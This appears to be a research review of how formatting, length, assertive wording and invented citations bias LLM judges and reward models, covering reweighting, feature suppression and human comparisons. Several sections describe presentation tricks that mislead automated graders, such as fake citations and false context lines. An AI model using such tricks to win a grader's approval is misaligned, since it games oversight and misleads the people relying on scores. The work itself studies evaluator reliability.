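Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, as a reward model on 74,508 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset. It scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, which in z units is 1.16, 0.54 and −0.19. Discrimination is therefore 0.54 and the bonus is (1.16 + 0.19)/2, or about 0.67, so style counted for slightly more than correctness. From these two numbers, the formula predicts 89% on Easy and 45% on Hard, so a constant bonus explains most of the pattern.

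The researchers then tried to remove the bias by changing how much each training pair counts, a method they call patterning. They first estimated how the reward model's losses on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs would respond if a given training pair counted for more. To do this, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model and measured whether the loss on that training pair rose and fell together with the losses on RM-Bench. The estimates form a matrix, χ, with a row for each of the three groups and a column for each training pair. Next they chose the changes in loss that they wanted, dμ, and worked backwards to the weights:

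ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)ⱼ

The weight of training pair j is ρⱼ, and α sets the strength of the intervention. χ⁺, the pseudo-inverse of χ, gives the smallest overall change in the weights that should produce the desired effect. The target, (2, −1, −2), was a higher loss on Easy pairs and lower losses on Normal and Hard ones. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

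The new model scored 73.6% on easy, 69.1% on normal and 56.6% on hard comparisons, or 0.63, 0.50 and 0.17 in z units. The bonus fell from 0.67 to about 0.23, while discrimination went from 0.54 to 0.50. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points even though the model got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These figures are approximate because each score is an average over categories, and the z value of an average differs from the average of the z values. Wang and colleagues also publish scores for each category, with safety split in two, and the same calculation for these scores gives the following.

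| Category | d before | d after | b before | b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Maths | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Code | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Safety, harmless requests | 1.42 | 0.69 | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| Safety, harmful requests | 2.20 | 2.51 | 0.25 | −0.71 |

In chat, the bonus disappeared and the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. In code, the model performed close to chance when both answers had the same style, and reweighting changed nothing. For harmless requests, the correction went too far. The right answer to these is usually a full reply and the wrong one a refusal, and the new model's preference for brevity made it more likely to choose refusals. The researchers traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Resetting the weights of those pairs to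 1 undid about two thirds of the damage.

A finer target, with separate goals for each category, barely affected results on the harmless requests. But it gained less on Hard pairs (10.2 points) and lowered the score on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. Because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the final scores, a good result on it partly reflects tuning to that benchmark. The method also needs a lot of computing. Estimating χ took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, though the same weights then worked nearly as well on smaller and larger Gemma models.

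In the chat results, the reweighted model scored 65.5% on Easy pairs and 65.9% on Hard ones, so on average it no longer favoured either style. But it scored 74.3% on Normal pairs, and all three scores should be about equal if style no longer affected its choices. Perhaps the model still favours the richer style in some pairs and the plainer one in others, which would cancel out on average but make comparisons between styles noisier.

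### Newer reward models

The 2024 scores are now well out of date. *Open Rubric System* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 86.5% on Hard pairs. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) gives scores for RM-R1 and BR-RM, two reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. The last two columns below use the same formulas as before.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
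| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.64 | 0.39 |

The two Skywork models start from language models of the same family and size, so most of the difference between them must come from how Skywork trained them. The bonus fell by about two fifths, but discrimination changed more. The smaller bonus alone would have raised Hard accuracy from 46.6% to about 61%, while the change in discrimination alone would have raised it to about 84%. So the newer model does better on Hard pairs mainly because it is better at recognising wrong answers, whereas Patterning improved mainly by reducing the bonus.

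Wang and colleagues report that Skywork selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million for the second version. Reward models trained on small datasets still do much worse on Hard pairs than on Normal ones. Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained reward models on about 40,500 pairs in *AdaJudge*. Their best model built on Qwen3-8B scored 76.8% on Normal pairs and 43.0% on Hard ones, while Skywork's second-generation model built on Qwen3-8B scores 85.7% and 70.1%. The two models also differ in architecture and training method, so the amount of data may not account for the whole gap.

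Miao and colleagues also report that one reward model's Hard accuracy fell even though the model improved. They changed how a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, combines information from different parts of an answer. Normal accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.0%, but Hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. In the formula, discrimination rose from 0.26 to 0.41 and the bonus from 0.60 to 1.11. Someone looking only at Hard accuracy would conclude that the model had become worse at spotting errors.

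The best overall averages are now above 90%. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 92.8% for the second-generation Skywork model built on Llama and 91.5% for its own system, which uses the language model Qwen3.5-27B. Models that score this high make few mistakes on matched pairs, so future tests of whether formatting hides errors will need errors that are harder to detect.

### What changes besides the markdown

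The three styles differ in length. The counts below give the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the right answers for each style.

| Category | Concise | Plain | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Maths | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

In safety, the plain and markdown versions must differ in content, because deleting asterisks and hyphens cannot halve the length of an answer. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to get past a bank's security system. The model refuses and suggests contacting the bank in both versions, but the markdown version also has a list, under its own heading, with advice such as choosing strong passwords. If a reward model scores the markdown version higher, the reason may be the layout, the length or the added advice.

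Length confounds the comparison least in code, where the markdown version is only 6% longer than the plain one. But code is also where reward models are worst at telling right answers from wrong ones. The leading model of 2024 scored 56.9% on Normal code pairs, which leaves little room for formatting to lower the score further. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in a much larger model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. In maths and code, its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, even though none of the answers in that comparison contained markdown.

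The leading model's bonus works out to about 1.02 in chat, 0.86 in maths and 0.60 in code. Markdown answers are longer than concise ones by about 380 tokens in chat, 400 in maths and 160 in code, so the bonus was smallest where the styles differ least in length. This is roughly the pattern a bonus for length would produce, but the evidence isn't conclusive because there are only three categories and they differ in many other ways.

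Wang and colleagues offer better evidence. Their reweighting tended to give less weight to training pairs in which the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one (a correlation of −0.23). The correlations with extra bullet points and headers were weaker, at −0.07 and −0.06. Among the 17,029 pairs whose answers differed by fewer than 30 words, both were close to zero (0.005 and −0.02). The researchers conclude that patterning was not really acting on formatting separately from length. Much of the bonus it removed was therefore probably for length.

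Detail can also change the error itself by adding a false explanation. One code problem asks for a function that rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded away from zero. The wrong solution uses Python's built-in rounding, which rounds 14.5 to 14 instead of 15. The concise version gives only the function, while the detailed versions add the false claim that Python rounds halves away from zero. If a reward model has learned how Python rounds, it can detect the mistake in two places in the detailed versions instead of one.

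### Comparing pairs with matching formats

The three published averages cannot show whether markdown hides errors. The wrong answer is in markdown in none of the three Easy pairs, one of the Normal pairs and two of the Hard pairs. If markdown does hide errors, with an effect of size h as before, it would lower the average z values by 0, h/3 and 2h/3. An extra bonus of h/3 combined with a fall of h/3 in discrimination would change these values by the same amounts. The bonus of 0.67 in the Gemma model could therefore be partly due to hiding.

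A similar ambiguity affects *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which used RM-Bench to test judges that first write a list of criteria. It kept the right answer concise and changed the wrong one from concise to plain text to markdown. The judges' accuracy generally fell, most sharply in chat and safety.

We need the separate results for the three kinds of Normal pair, but Liu and colleagues report them for only one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, and only for chat. They give averages for all the others.

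| Both answers | Correct choices | d |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.61% | 0.98 |
| Detailed plain text | 66.12% | 0.42 |
| Detailed markdown | 66.67% | 0.43 |

Adding markdown to detailed answers made almost no difference. The model chose correctly in 121 plain pairs and 122 markdown pairs, assuming the chat set has 183 questions. The paper gives that size in the text and 129 in a table, but only 183 fits these percentages. This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence on whether markdown hides errors, and it shows no sign of that.

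But the sample is small. If we treat the two sets of pairs as independent, the difference is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The interval may be narrower because the same questions appear in both formats, but calculating it would require the results for each question. A five-point fall, which would matter a good deal in training, could easily go unnoticed.

The drop from concise to detailed answers is much larger, at 17.5 points. An error is probably harder to find in 400 tokens than in 40, but answer length may also affect the scores directly. In chat, the wrong answers are longer than the right ones in both detailed styles (406 tokens against 351 in plain text, and 489 against 423 in markdown), while concise right and wrong answers both average 40 tokens. A reward model with a bonus for length would therefore favor the wrong answer in the detailed pairs, even though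 their styles are meant to match, and this may account for some of the drop. The comparison between plain text and markdown is more reliable, because the wrong answers are about 16% longer in both.

FsfairX is also an old model with a strong style bias. In chat, it scored 93.3% on Easy pairs and 18.6% on Hard ones. Newer reward models might behave differently, and testing them would take little compute. Liu and colleagues have released their data and code, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model can quickly score RM-Bench's roughly 8,000 answers, including those to the 129 chat questions. Separate results for plain and markdown pairs from a dozen current models would be better evidence of whether formatting hides errors than another set of Hard scores.

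### Suppressing the response to markdown

Another approach is to make a reward model less sensitive to markdown and see whether it then judges matched pairs better. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this, although its aim was to reduce the bonus for markdown. It used sparse autoencoders, which break down a neural network's internal activity into many separate signals called features. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in markdown and then copied each one without the markdown, keeping the wording the same. These pairs avoid the differences in length and content that complicate RM-Bench.

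The researchers looked for features that were consistently more active for the markdown copies, then set the ten strongest to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. This method requires no retraining. Most of the features that responded to formatting were in the first few layers of the network. One feature in those layers, for example, responded to the double asterisks that mark bold type.

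Across six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1. By the formula, the average bonus fell by a third, from about 0.65 to 0.44. The remaining bonus presumably comes from length and any response to markdown that the method didn't remove.

Normal accuracy fell in all six models, by 1.0 point on average, which is fairly weak evidence against markdown hiding errors. If markdown had been lowering discrimination by 0.3 in pairs where both answers use it, removing that effect completely should have raised Normal accuracy by about 3 points. But only a third of Normal pairs contain markdown, and the method removed only part of the bonus. The method also slightly disturbs the model's other calculations, which could cancel out a small improvement.

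Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder intervention, subtracting the whole average difference in activity between markdown and plain answers. The Skywork model's Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%, but its Normal accuracy fell from 74.9% to 54.0% and its Easy accuracy fell to 20.8%. The Hard gain was misleading because the model had become a poor judge that strongly preferred plain text.

Features related to markdown may also sometimes help a reward model tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers took the ten features they had found in the Skywork model and suppressed them in the Tulu 3 reward model, Normal accuracy dropped from 73.8% to 63.4%. They suggest that Tulu uses some of the same signals to assess clarity or structure.

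## The same answer in markdown and in prose: LLM judges compared with human readers

RM-Bench's three styles differ in length and sometimes in content, so its scores can't show how much a rater likes markdown itself. A simpler test is to show a rater the same answer with and without markdown and ask which is better. In *Judging the Judges*, the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik did this with five LLM judges and, on a much smaller scale, with people. Most of the judges chose the markdown version far more often than the people did, and Soumik concludes that those judges are biased.

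### Fifty answers, each in two formats

Soumik used 50 questions, ten each in maths, factual knowledge, coding, following instructions and creative writing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a markdown version and a plain prose version of each answer. The judges compared the two versions in both orders. They could choose either one or call a tie, which was the right verdict because the content was the same.

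The bias score, which runs from −1 to +1, is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. A judge that picks markdown 88% of the time and prose 12% of the time scores +0.76, and so does one that picks markdown 76% of the time and calls a tie otherwise. A judge can have preferences and still score zero if it favors markdown on some questions and prose on equally many others.

| Judge | All topics | Maths | Factual | Coding | Instructions | Creative writing |
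|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.85 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Averaged over the five judges, the preference was strongest for factual questions (0.76) and maths (0.71) and almost absent for creative writing (0.06). Each topic score comes from only ten answers, judged twice, so small differences mean little. GPT-4o's −0.15 in coding, for example, is compatible with no preference. The judge models are also at least a year old.

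Some of the preference could be for length, if the markdown versions were longer. In a separate test with padded answers, the Gemini judges and Llama leaned towards the longer answer. But Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one (−0.12), so length probably doesn't explain its strong preference for markdown.

### Bias or readability

Soumik acknowledges that markdown may make technical answers easier to read, which would explain the pattern across topics. A list helps with the steps of a calculation but does little for a short story. If so, the judges' preference reflects a real advantage, and some of the questions should not have had "tie" as the correct answer.

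CNTI, a research center on news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India for its study *Chatbot Experience*. Interviewees liked short bullet points under clear headlines, with some bold type and plenty of white space, and described this layout as easy to scan. That is a benefit, but someone who scans an answer may also check it less carefully.

Votes on real answers give some support to the idea that people like formatting more where it is useful. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous models. After allowing for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into one of about 54% to 46%. The increase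 in odds fell to 11% when they also allowed for length and language.

Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning in coding tasks, but 6% lower odds in writing tasks. Bold text was associated with 27% higher odds in explanations and 15% higher odds in writing. Its estimate for translation was negative, but the interval included zero. The clear preference that the LLM judges showed in maths did not appear here. The estimate for bold text in maths was 16% higher odds, but that interval also included zero. These differences between tasks are only suggestive, because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks with keyword rules that they had not validated.

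Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether adjusting for formatting brings the ranking of models closer to their scores on capability tests, as it should if the preference for formatting is pure bias. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, went from 0.717 to 0.703. The interval for the change included zero, as it did for six other benchmarks, so the adjustment had no demonstrable effect on the match. They conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation and holds content fixed could separate bias from the possibility that better models format more.

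Soumik's pairs hold content fixed, so the judges can't have chosen markdown because those answers contained better information. But they may have chosen it because it made the answers easier to read. The pattern across topics can't show whether they did. Good technical answers often use markdown, and if models learn to associate the two, they will favor markdown most in technical topics even where it adds nothing.

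### Two annotators and thirty pairs

To test whether people share the LLM judges' preferences, Soumik drew 30 of the 50 pairs and asked annotators which version they would rather read and use. The results come from two annotators, Soumik and one volunteer. Which version came first was randomized separately for each person.

One annotator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, for a combined 57% (34 of 60 choices). They agreed on 53% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected if they had chosen independently at those rates, so one annotator's choice was almost no help in predicting the other's.

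A third annotator, also a volunteer, picked the first answer every time and always gave the same confidence rating. Because the order was random, this produced 14 choices for markdown and 16 for prose. Soumik excluded this person, which seems right, since nothing in the ratings suggests that they read the answers. Including their choices would have lowered the human figure to 53%.

On the same 30 pairs, the judges chose as follows. The remainder are ties.

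| Rater | Markdown | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | 57% | 43% |

If the 60 human choices were independent, the 95% interval would be

0.57 ± 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 60) ≈ 0.57 ± 0.13,

or about 44% to 70%. Soumik gives the same margin and points out that even 70% is far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%.

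But the choices are not independent, because only two people made them. The interval is a fair guide to how these two would choose on more pairs of this kind, but a poor guide to how people in general would choose, because people may differ widely in how much they like bullet points. An interval for the average reader, calculated from the two annotators' separate rates, would run from 0% to 100%. One of the two also designed the study, so that person knew the hypothesis when choosing, and could see which version was in markdown.

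### Whether "bias" follows

Soumik defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers don't share. By that definition, the two Gemini judges and Claude Sonnet 4 were biased toward markdown relative to these two people, since they chose it more often. Llama's 73% is only just outside the interval, but it understates Llama's preference for markdown, because Llama called ties on about a quarter of the pairs and almost never chose prose.

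Even with a thousand annotators, though, if a judge chose markdown more often than people did, that would not prove it overvalues markdown, because the rate also depends on how consistent the rater is. Suppose that a judge and a person both think markdown makes an answer 0.2 points better. If the judge's comparisons vary randomly by only 0.1 points, it will choose markdown about 98% of the time. If the person's vary by 1.1 points, because of mood or attention, they will choose it about 57% of the time. The low agreement between the annotators could come from this kind of inconsistency or from different tastes.

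The annotators also saw rendered markdown, while the judges received the raw markdown text, although Soumik describes the two inputs as exactly the same. A model processes every word of an answer, so it doesn't need a layout that is easy to scan. Choosing markdown could still be reasonable if the model were predicting what a human reader would find useful. Human preferences would then be the right standard, and the study would need many more human annotators to measure them.

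A larger comparison weakens the case for bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions with more structure, mostly lists, and then to rewrite them again without it. Three paid raters compared each pair, and the researchers took the majority verdict. Four reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as the human majorities did. The models disagreed with the majority on roughly 15% of the pairs, compared with more than half when the researchers had made answers vaguer or filled them with jargon.

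When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models to give less weight to structure, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. A sample of 100 pairs is too small to confirm the rise, but the result gives no reason to think that the models originally preferred structure more than people do.

This human figure is probably too high. Taking the majority vote of three raters exaggerates a preference they share. The published agreement rate implies that the raters were unanimous on 40 of the 95 pairs that had a clear majority, and split two to one on the other 55. An individual rater therefore chose structure less often than the majorities did, perhaps three quarters of the time. The instructions also asked raters to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have led them to give formatting extra weight.

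The paper's appendix gives a prompt for removing flattery where the prompt for removing structure should be. This may be only a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o really received the flattery prompt, some of the plain answers may have kept their lists.

Three quarters is still well above Soumik's 57%, and the two studies used different questions, raters and kinds of formatting. Together they suggest that many people moderately prefer structured answers and that some LLM judges prefer them much more consistently. It is still unclear whether those judges also give formatting too much weight.

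### Prompts that lower the score

Soumik also tested ways of prompting the judges to reduce such preferences, and reports the average effect across all the judges except Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict lowered the bias score by 0.14. Asking for a verdict twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and recording a tie if the verdicts differed, lowered it by 0.12. Combining both methods with a rubric lowered it by 0.26, from 0.84 to 0.58. The judges used the rubric to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning.

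The first two reductions add up to 0.26, so the rubric seems to have contributed little to the combined result, perhaps because clarity was one of its criteria and a judge can give credit for markdown under it. Asking twice cancels verdicts that depend on the order of the answers, but it doesn't change a judge's preference for markdown. The step-by-step analysis is therefore the only prompt change with a visible effect of its own, and most of the preference remained after it. None of these methods includes an instruction to ignore formatting, although Soumik recommends either adding one or giving all answers the same format before judging.

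These reductions come from the first version of the study, which always showed the markdown answer first. All five judges, including GPT-4o, scored between 0.76 and 0.92 in that version. Soumik had tested whether judges favored the first answer by showing them two identical answers, and found almost no preference. But a tie is the obvious verdict on identical answers, so this test could easily miss a judge that picks the first answer when the two differ slightly. The revised study added the reversed pairs, and the scores fell to those in the table of topics.

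Order can't explain the whole drop. In the first version, the four judges still scored about 0.72 when asked twice in opposite orders, which has nearly the same effect on the score as averaging over both orders. In the revised version, the same four average 0.49. The models themselves may have changed, because Soumik accessed GPT-4o and the Gemini judges through names that can point to different versions over time. Whatever the cause, the revised study did not reproduce the baseline used to measure the effects of the prompts, so those effects may be quite different for the judges as measured later.

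### How large the bonus is between equal answers

None of these pairs compares a right answer with a wrong one, so a judge that misses every error in markdown and a judge that misses none could both score +0.76. Any mistake Gemini 2.5 Flash made in its 50 answers would presumably appear in both versions. If a judge preferred the markdown version because the formatting hid the mistake, the verdict would look the same as any other choice of markdown.

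The pairs measure the formatting bonus, b, when the answers differ only in formatting. In the formula for pairs, two equally good answers leave no difference in quality for the judge to detect, so the chance of choosing markdown is Φ(b). With each tie counted as half a choice for each side, the bias scores give a b of 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.52 for Llama and 0.13 for GPT-4o. The two annotators' choices give 0.17.

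These numbers are not a reliable guide to pairs that differ in correctness, because they express the bonus relative to the random variation in a judge's comparisons. That variation is probably smaller when both answers contain the same statements, so a tiny bonus can decide nearly every verdict. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026) tested an LLM judge with answers in assertive and hedged wording. When two answers were equally correct, the judge chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases, which would be a b of about 2.7. But when it assessed answers one at a time, it was 99.8% accurate, with no meaningful difference between the two tones.

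A judge's preference for markdown may likewise settle ties without changing the verdict when one answer is clearly better, or it may be strong enough to outweigh an error the judge has noticed. Soumik's scores are consistent with both possibilities, because pairs of equal answers can't distinguish them. Measuring how much correctness a judge will give up for formatting requires pairs in which the formatted answer is wrong.

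## Wrong answers in professional layout against right answers in plain text

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Youbing Yin, Jingyu Wu and colleagues at the bank Capital One tested three LLM judges on 500 pairs of answers in which the wrong answer always looked better. All three judges chose the right answer in more than 90% of the pairs. But the judges never compared the same answers without the difference in layout, so we can't tell how many of their errors the layout caused.

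### Five hundred arithmetic problems

The problems come from MR-GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with worked solutions, some of them wrong. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the right and wrong solutions in each pair. It converted the wrong one to LaTeX, a code for typesetting equations, gave each step a header and put a box around the final answer. The researchers instructed it to keep the same steps and leave any mistakes alone. It converted the right solution to plain text. The two solutions appeared in random order. The researchers read 50 of the rewritten pairs and found that the rewriting had preserved the content.

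One problem asks for the total number of pieces of fruit George has if he has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. 45% of 200 is 90, so he has 290 pears and 490 pieces of fruit, which is the plain solution's answer. The formatted solution has three headed steps. The first defines *b* as bananas and *p* as pears. The second takes 45% of 200 and sets *p* to 90, which is only how many more pears than bananas he has. The third adds 90 and 200 and puts the total, 290, in a box.

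A "Calculate pears" header may make the 90 look correct, but the solution also has a separate line setting *p* to 45% of *b*, which plainly contradicts the question.

The judges were told to pick the correct solution, focus on factual correctness and avoid bias, and were not allowed to explain their choice. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 97.6% of pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Google's Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. The table lists each judge's errors out of 500 pairs for this test and for three other ways of making a wrong answer more impressive.

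| Judge | Textbook layout | Extra length | Assertive wording | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 30 | 5 | 106 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 25 | 38 | 144 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 44 | 118 | 36 | 245 |

With invented citations, accuracy was only 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss and 51.0% for Gemma, which is about chance. However, the citation pairs come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so they differ from the layout pairs in subject as well as presentation. Claude made only 5 errors on the pairs with assertive wording, which also come from TruthfulQA, so the misconceptions were probably not hard for it. The citations must therefore account for most of its 106 errors on the citation pairs.

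Unlike a header, a citation also gives a judge a reason to believe the answer. One wrong answer cites an invented 2021 paper to support the claim that phones die if charged past 100%. A judge that can't look the paper up might reasonably treat the citation as some evidence.

The test of extra length is a closer comparison, since it also uses school maths. Claude and Gemma made more than twice as many errors when the wrong solution was longer as when it was better formatted, while gpt-oss made about the same number in both tests. However, the two tests use different pairs, which may not be equally difficult.

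### How many errors the layout caused

Claude made 12 errors on the 500 style-conflict pairs, an accuracy of 97.6%. From this we can infer only that discrimination, minus any hiding and any bonus, is about 1.98. To measure the layout's effect on accuracy, we would need Claude's error count on the same pairs with both solutions in plain text. If it had made 12 errors there too, the layout would have made no difference, but if it had made 2, the layout would have added 10 errors.

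The layout can't have caused more errors than the judges made, so it misled Claude in at most 2.4% of pairs, gpt-oss in at most 4.8% and Gemma in at most 8.8%. Any harm to accuracy on problems like these was small, at least for Claude.

A low error rate doesn't show that a judge ignores layout, though. The researchers always put the layout on the wrong solution, so a judge that disliked LaTeX would have looked especially accurate. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing out a verdict. The median model's accuracy was 66% on ordinary pairs, 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation, and 41% when the better answer had it. The models penalized whichever answer contained the citation, so a test with citations only on worse answers would have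 made this bias look like good judgement.

Lukassen and colleagues tested length but not formatting. All five of the 2026 LLM judges in their study, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were less likely to choose the better answer when the researchers had padded it. Textbook layout usually makes a solution longer, so a bias against length could have helped the judges in the Capital One study reject the wrong answers.

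Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, measured the missing baseline, the error rate without added formatting, for a weaker judge. They ran Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of one correct and one subtly wrong answer. The judge chose the wrong answer in 36.6% of pairs, and in 40.5% after another model rewrote the wrong answers with more attractive formatting. That is about 227 errors before and 251 after, so the judge would have made roughly nine tenths of the errors without the extra formatting.

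Even the increase of 24 errors is uncertain. If we treat the two runs as independent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, which is larger than the increase. Lai and colleagues were also searching for changes that mislead judges and kept only those that raised the error rate, which favors increases due to chance. Many of the original answers probably had markdown already, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them.

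### When the judge can work out the answer

A judge can get the pears problem right without reading either solution closely, by working out that the total is 490 and choosing the solution that ends with it. The layout is then unlikely to mislead the judge, because the judge doesn't need to find the false step. The box may even help by making the wrong total easy to spot.

Lai and colleagues' results by subject fit this explanation. Extra formatting raised Qwen3-8B's error rate by 1.6 points in maths and by 7.9 points in logical reasoning. But other kinds of misleading presentation can still mislead judges in maths. Averaged over seven small judges and all the changes Lai and colleagues kept, the error rate rose most in maths, by 11.1 points.

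A test can stop a judge from relying on the final number by putting an error in the reasoning and leaving the number correct. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this kind of test in *Justice or Prejudice?* to measure what they call fallacy oversight. An example is the claim that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. Six judges scored between 0.917 and 0.985, on a scale where 1 is meant to be best. These scores are hard to interpret because the published formula counts verdicts that stay the same, but a verdict should change once the better answer contains a fallacy.

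When Lukassen and colleagues reran the test, they counted a changed verdict as the correct response. For the median typed decision model, breaking an answer's reasoning lowered the probability of that answer by an average of 0.83. These models could evidently find a false step even though both answers ended with the right result. The researchers didn't vary the layout, but their pairs would suit a test of whether formatting hides errors. An experimenter could present the sound and the broken reasoning in both plain text and markdown, and raters couldn't find the error by checking the final number.

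Other errors can't be settled by calculation. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. They matched each wrong answer with similar correct ones. One cites the same standard but concerns a date when it still applied. Another cites an older standard that a newer one has updated but not replaced. A judge that objects to every old standard would catch all the wrong answers but also reject these correct ones. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the judge said that the standard had been replaced.

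They then varied what the judges saw alongside the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 errors when it saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the two standards, but no sentence that mentioned the replacement. It caught 1 when they added a line from an incomplete record, which wrongly listed the replaced standard as in force. With that line added, the number of errors caught fell from 23 to 9 for GPT-5.5, from 17 to 9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13 to 0 for Gemma 4 26B.

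The added line is false information, so these results aren't evidence about formatting. But the researchers also tested the judges without the line, so they know the judges could catch most of these errors. A study of layout could do the same with errors of this kind, showing judges the wrong answers and their correct look-alikes in both plain text and markdown.

### Better formatting on the less preferred answer

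Zhou and colleagues tested for beauty bias by counting how many of a judge's correct verdicts flipped once the worse answer had the better formatting, so the judge's verdict on each original pair served as the baseline. They used 304 pairs of answers that people had already compared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, judged about 267 of the original pairs correctly, and its verdict flipped on about 59 of those, or 22.1%.

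| Rater | Flipped by formatting | Flipped by citations and other signs of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| o4-mini | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 20.4% | 3.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 46.8% | 6.6% |

The last two are reward models. Formatting flipped between 35% and 50% of the correct verdicts of four others, apart from a second version-2 Skywork model, for which it flipped 22.2%.

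This is the reverse of the Capital One results, where citations misled judges far more often than layout did. The judges are different, but the difference in the answer pairs probably matters more. In an arithmetic problem, one answer is right and the judge has to identify it. In Zhou and colleagues' pairs, the better answer is the one people preferred, and clear formatting may be part of what makes an answer better. A judge can reasonably use formatting to choose between two answers of similar quality, but not to decide which arithmetic answer is correct.

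Zhou and colleagues had two PhD students check a sample of the altered pairs. Ignoring the added formatting, the students found that the originally better answer was still better in 14 of 16 formatting pairs. In the other two, the rewriting had changed which answer was better, so a judge that changed its verdict might have been right. If that rate is typical, such pairs could account for a good part of the 12% to 14% of verdicts that Kimi-K2 and o4-mini changed. But with only 16 pairs checked, the true share of such pairs could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%.

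One pair that the researchers discarded shows how this can happen. The user writes, "I want to argue with you." The better answer offers a civil debate and asks for a topic. A model rewrote the worse answer to look more attractive, turning it into a guide to productive arguments with a heading and a series of steps. The researchers' checking model then rated the rewrite as the better answer because it had added useful advice.

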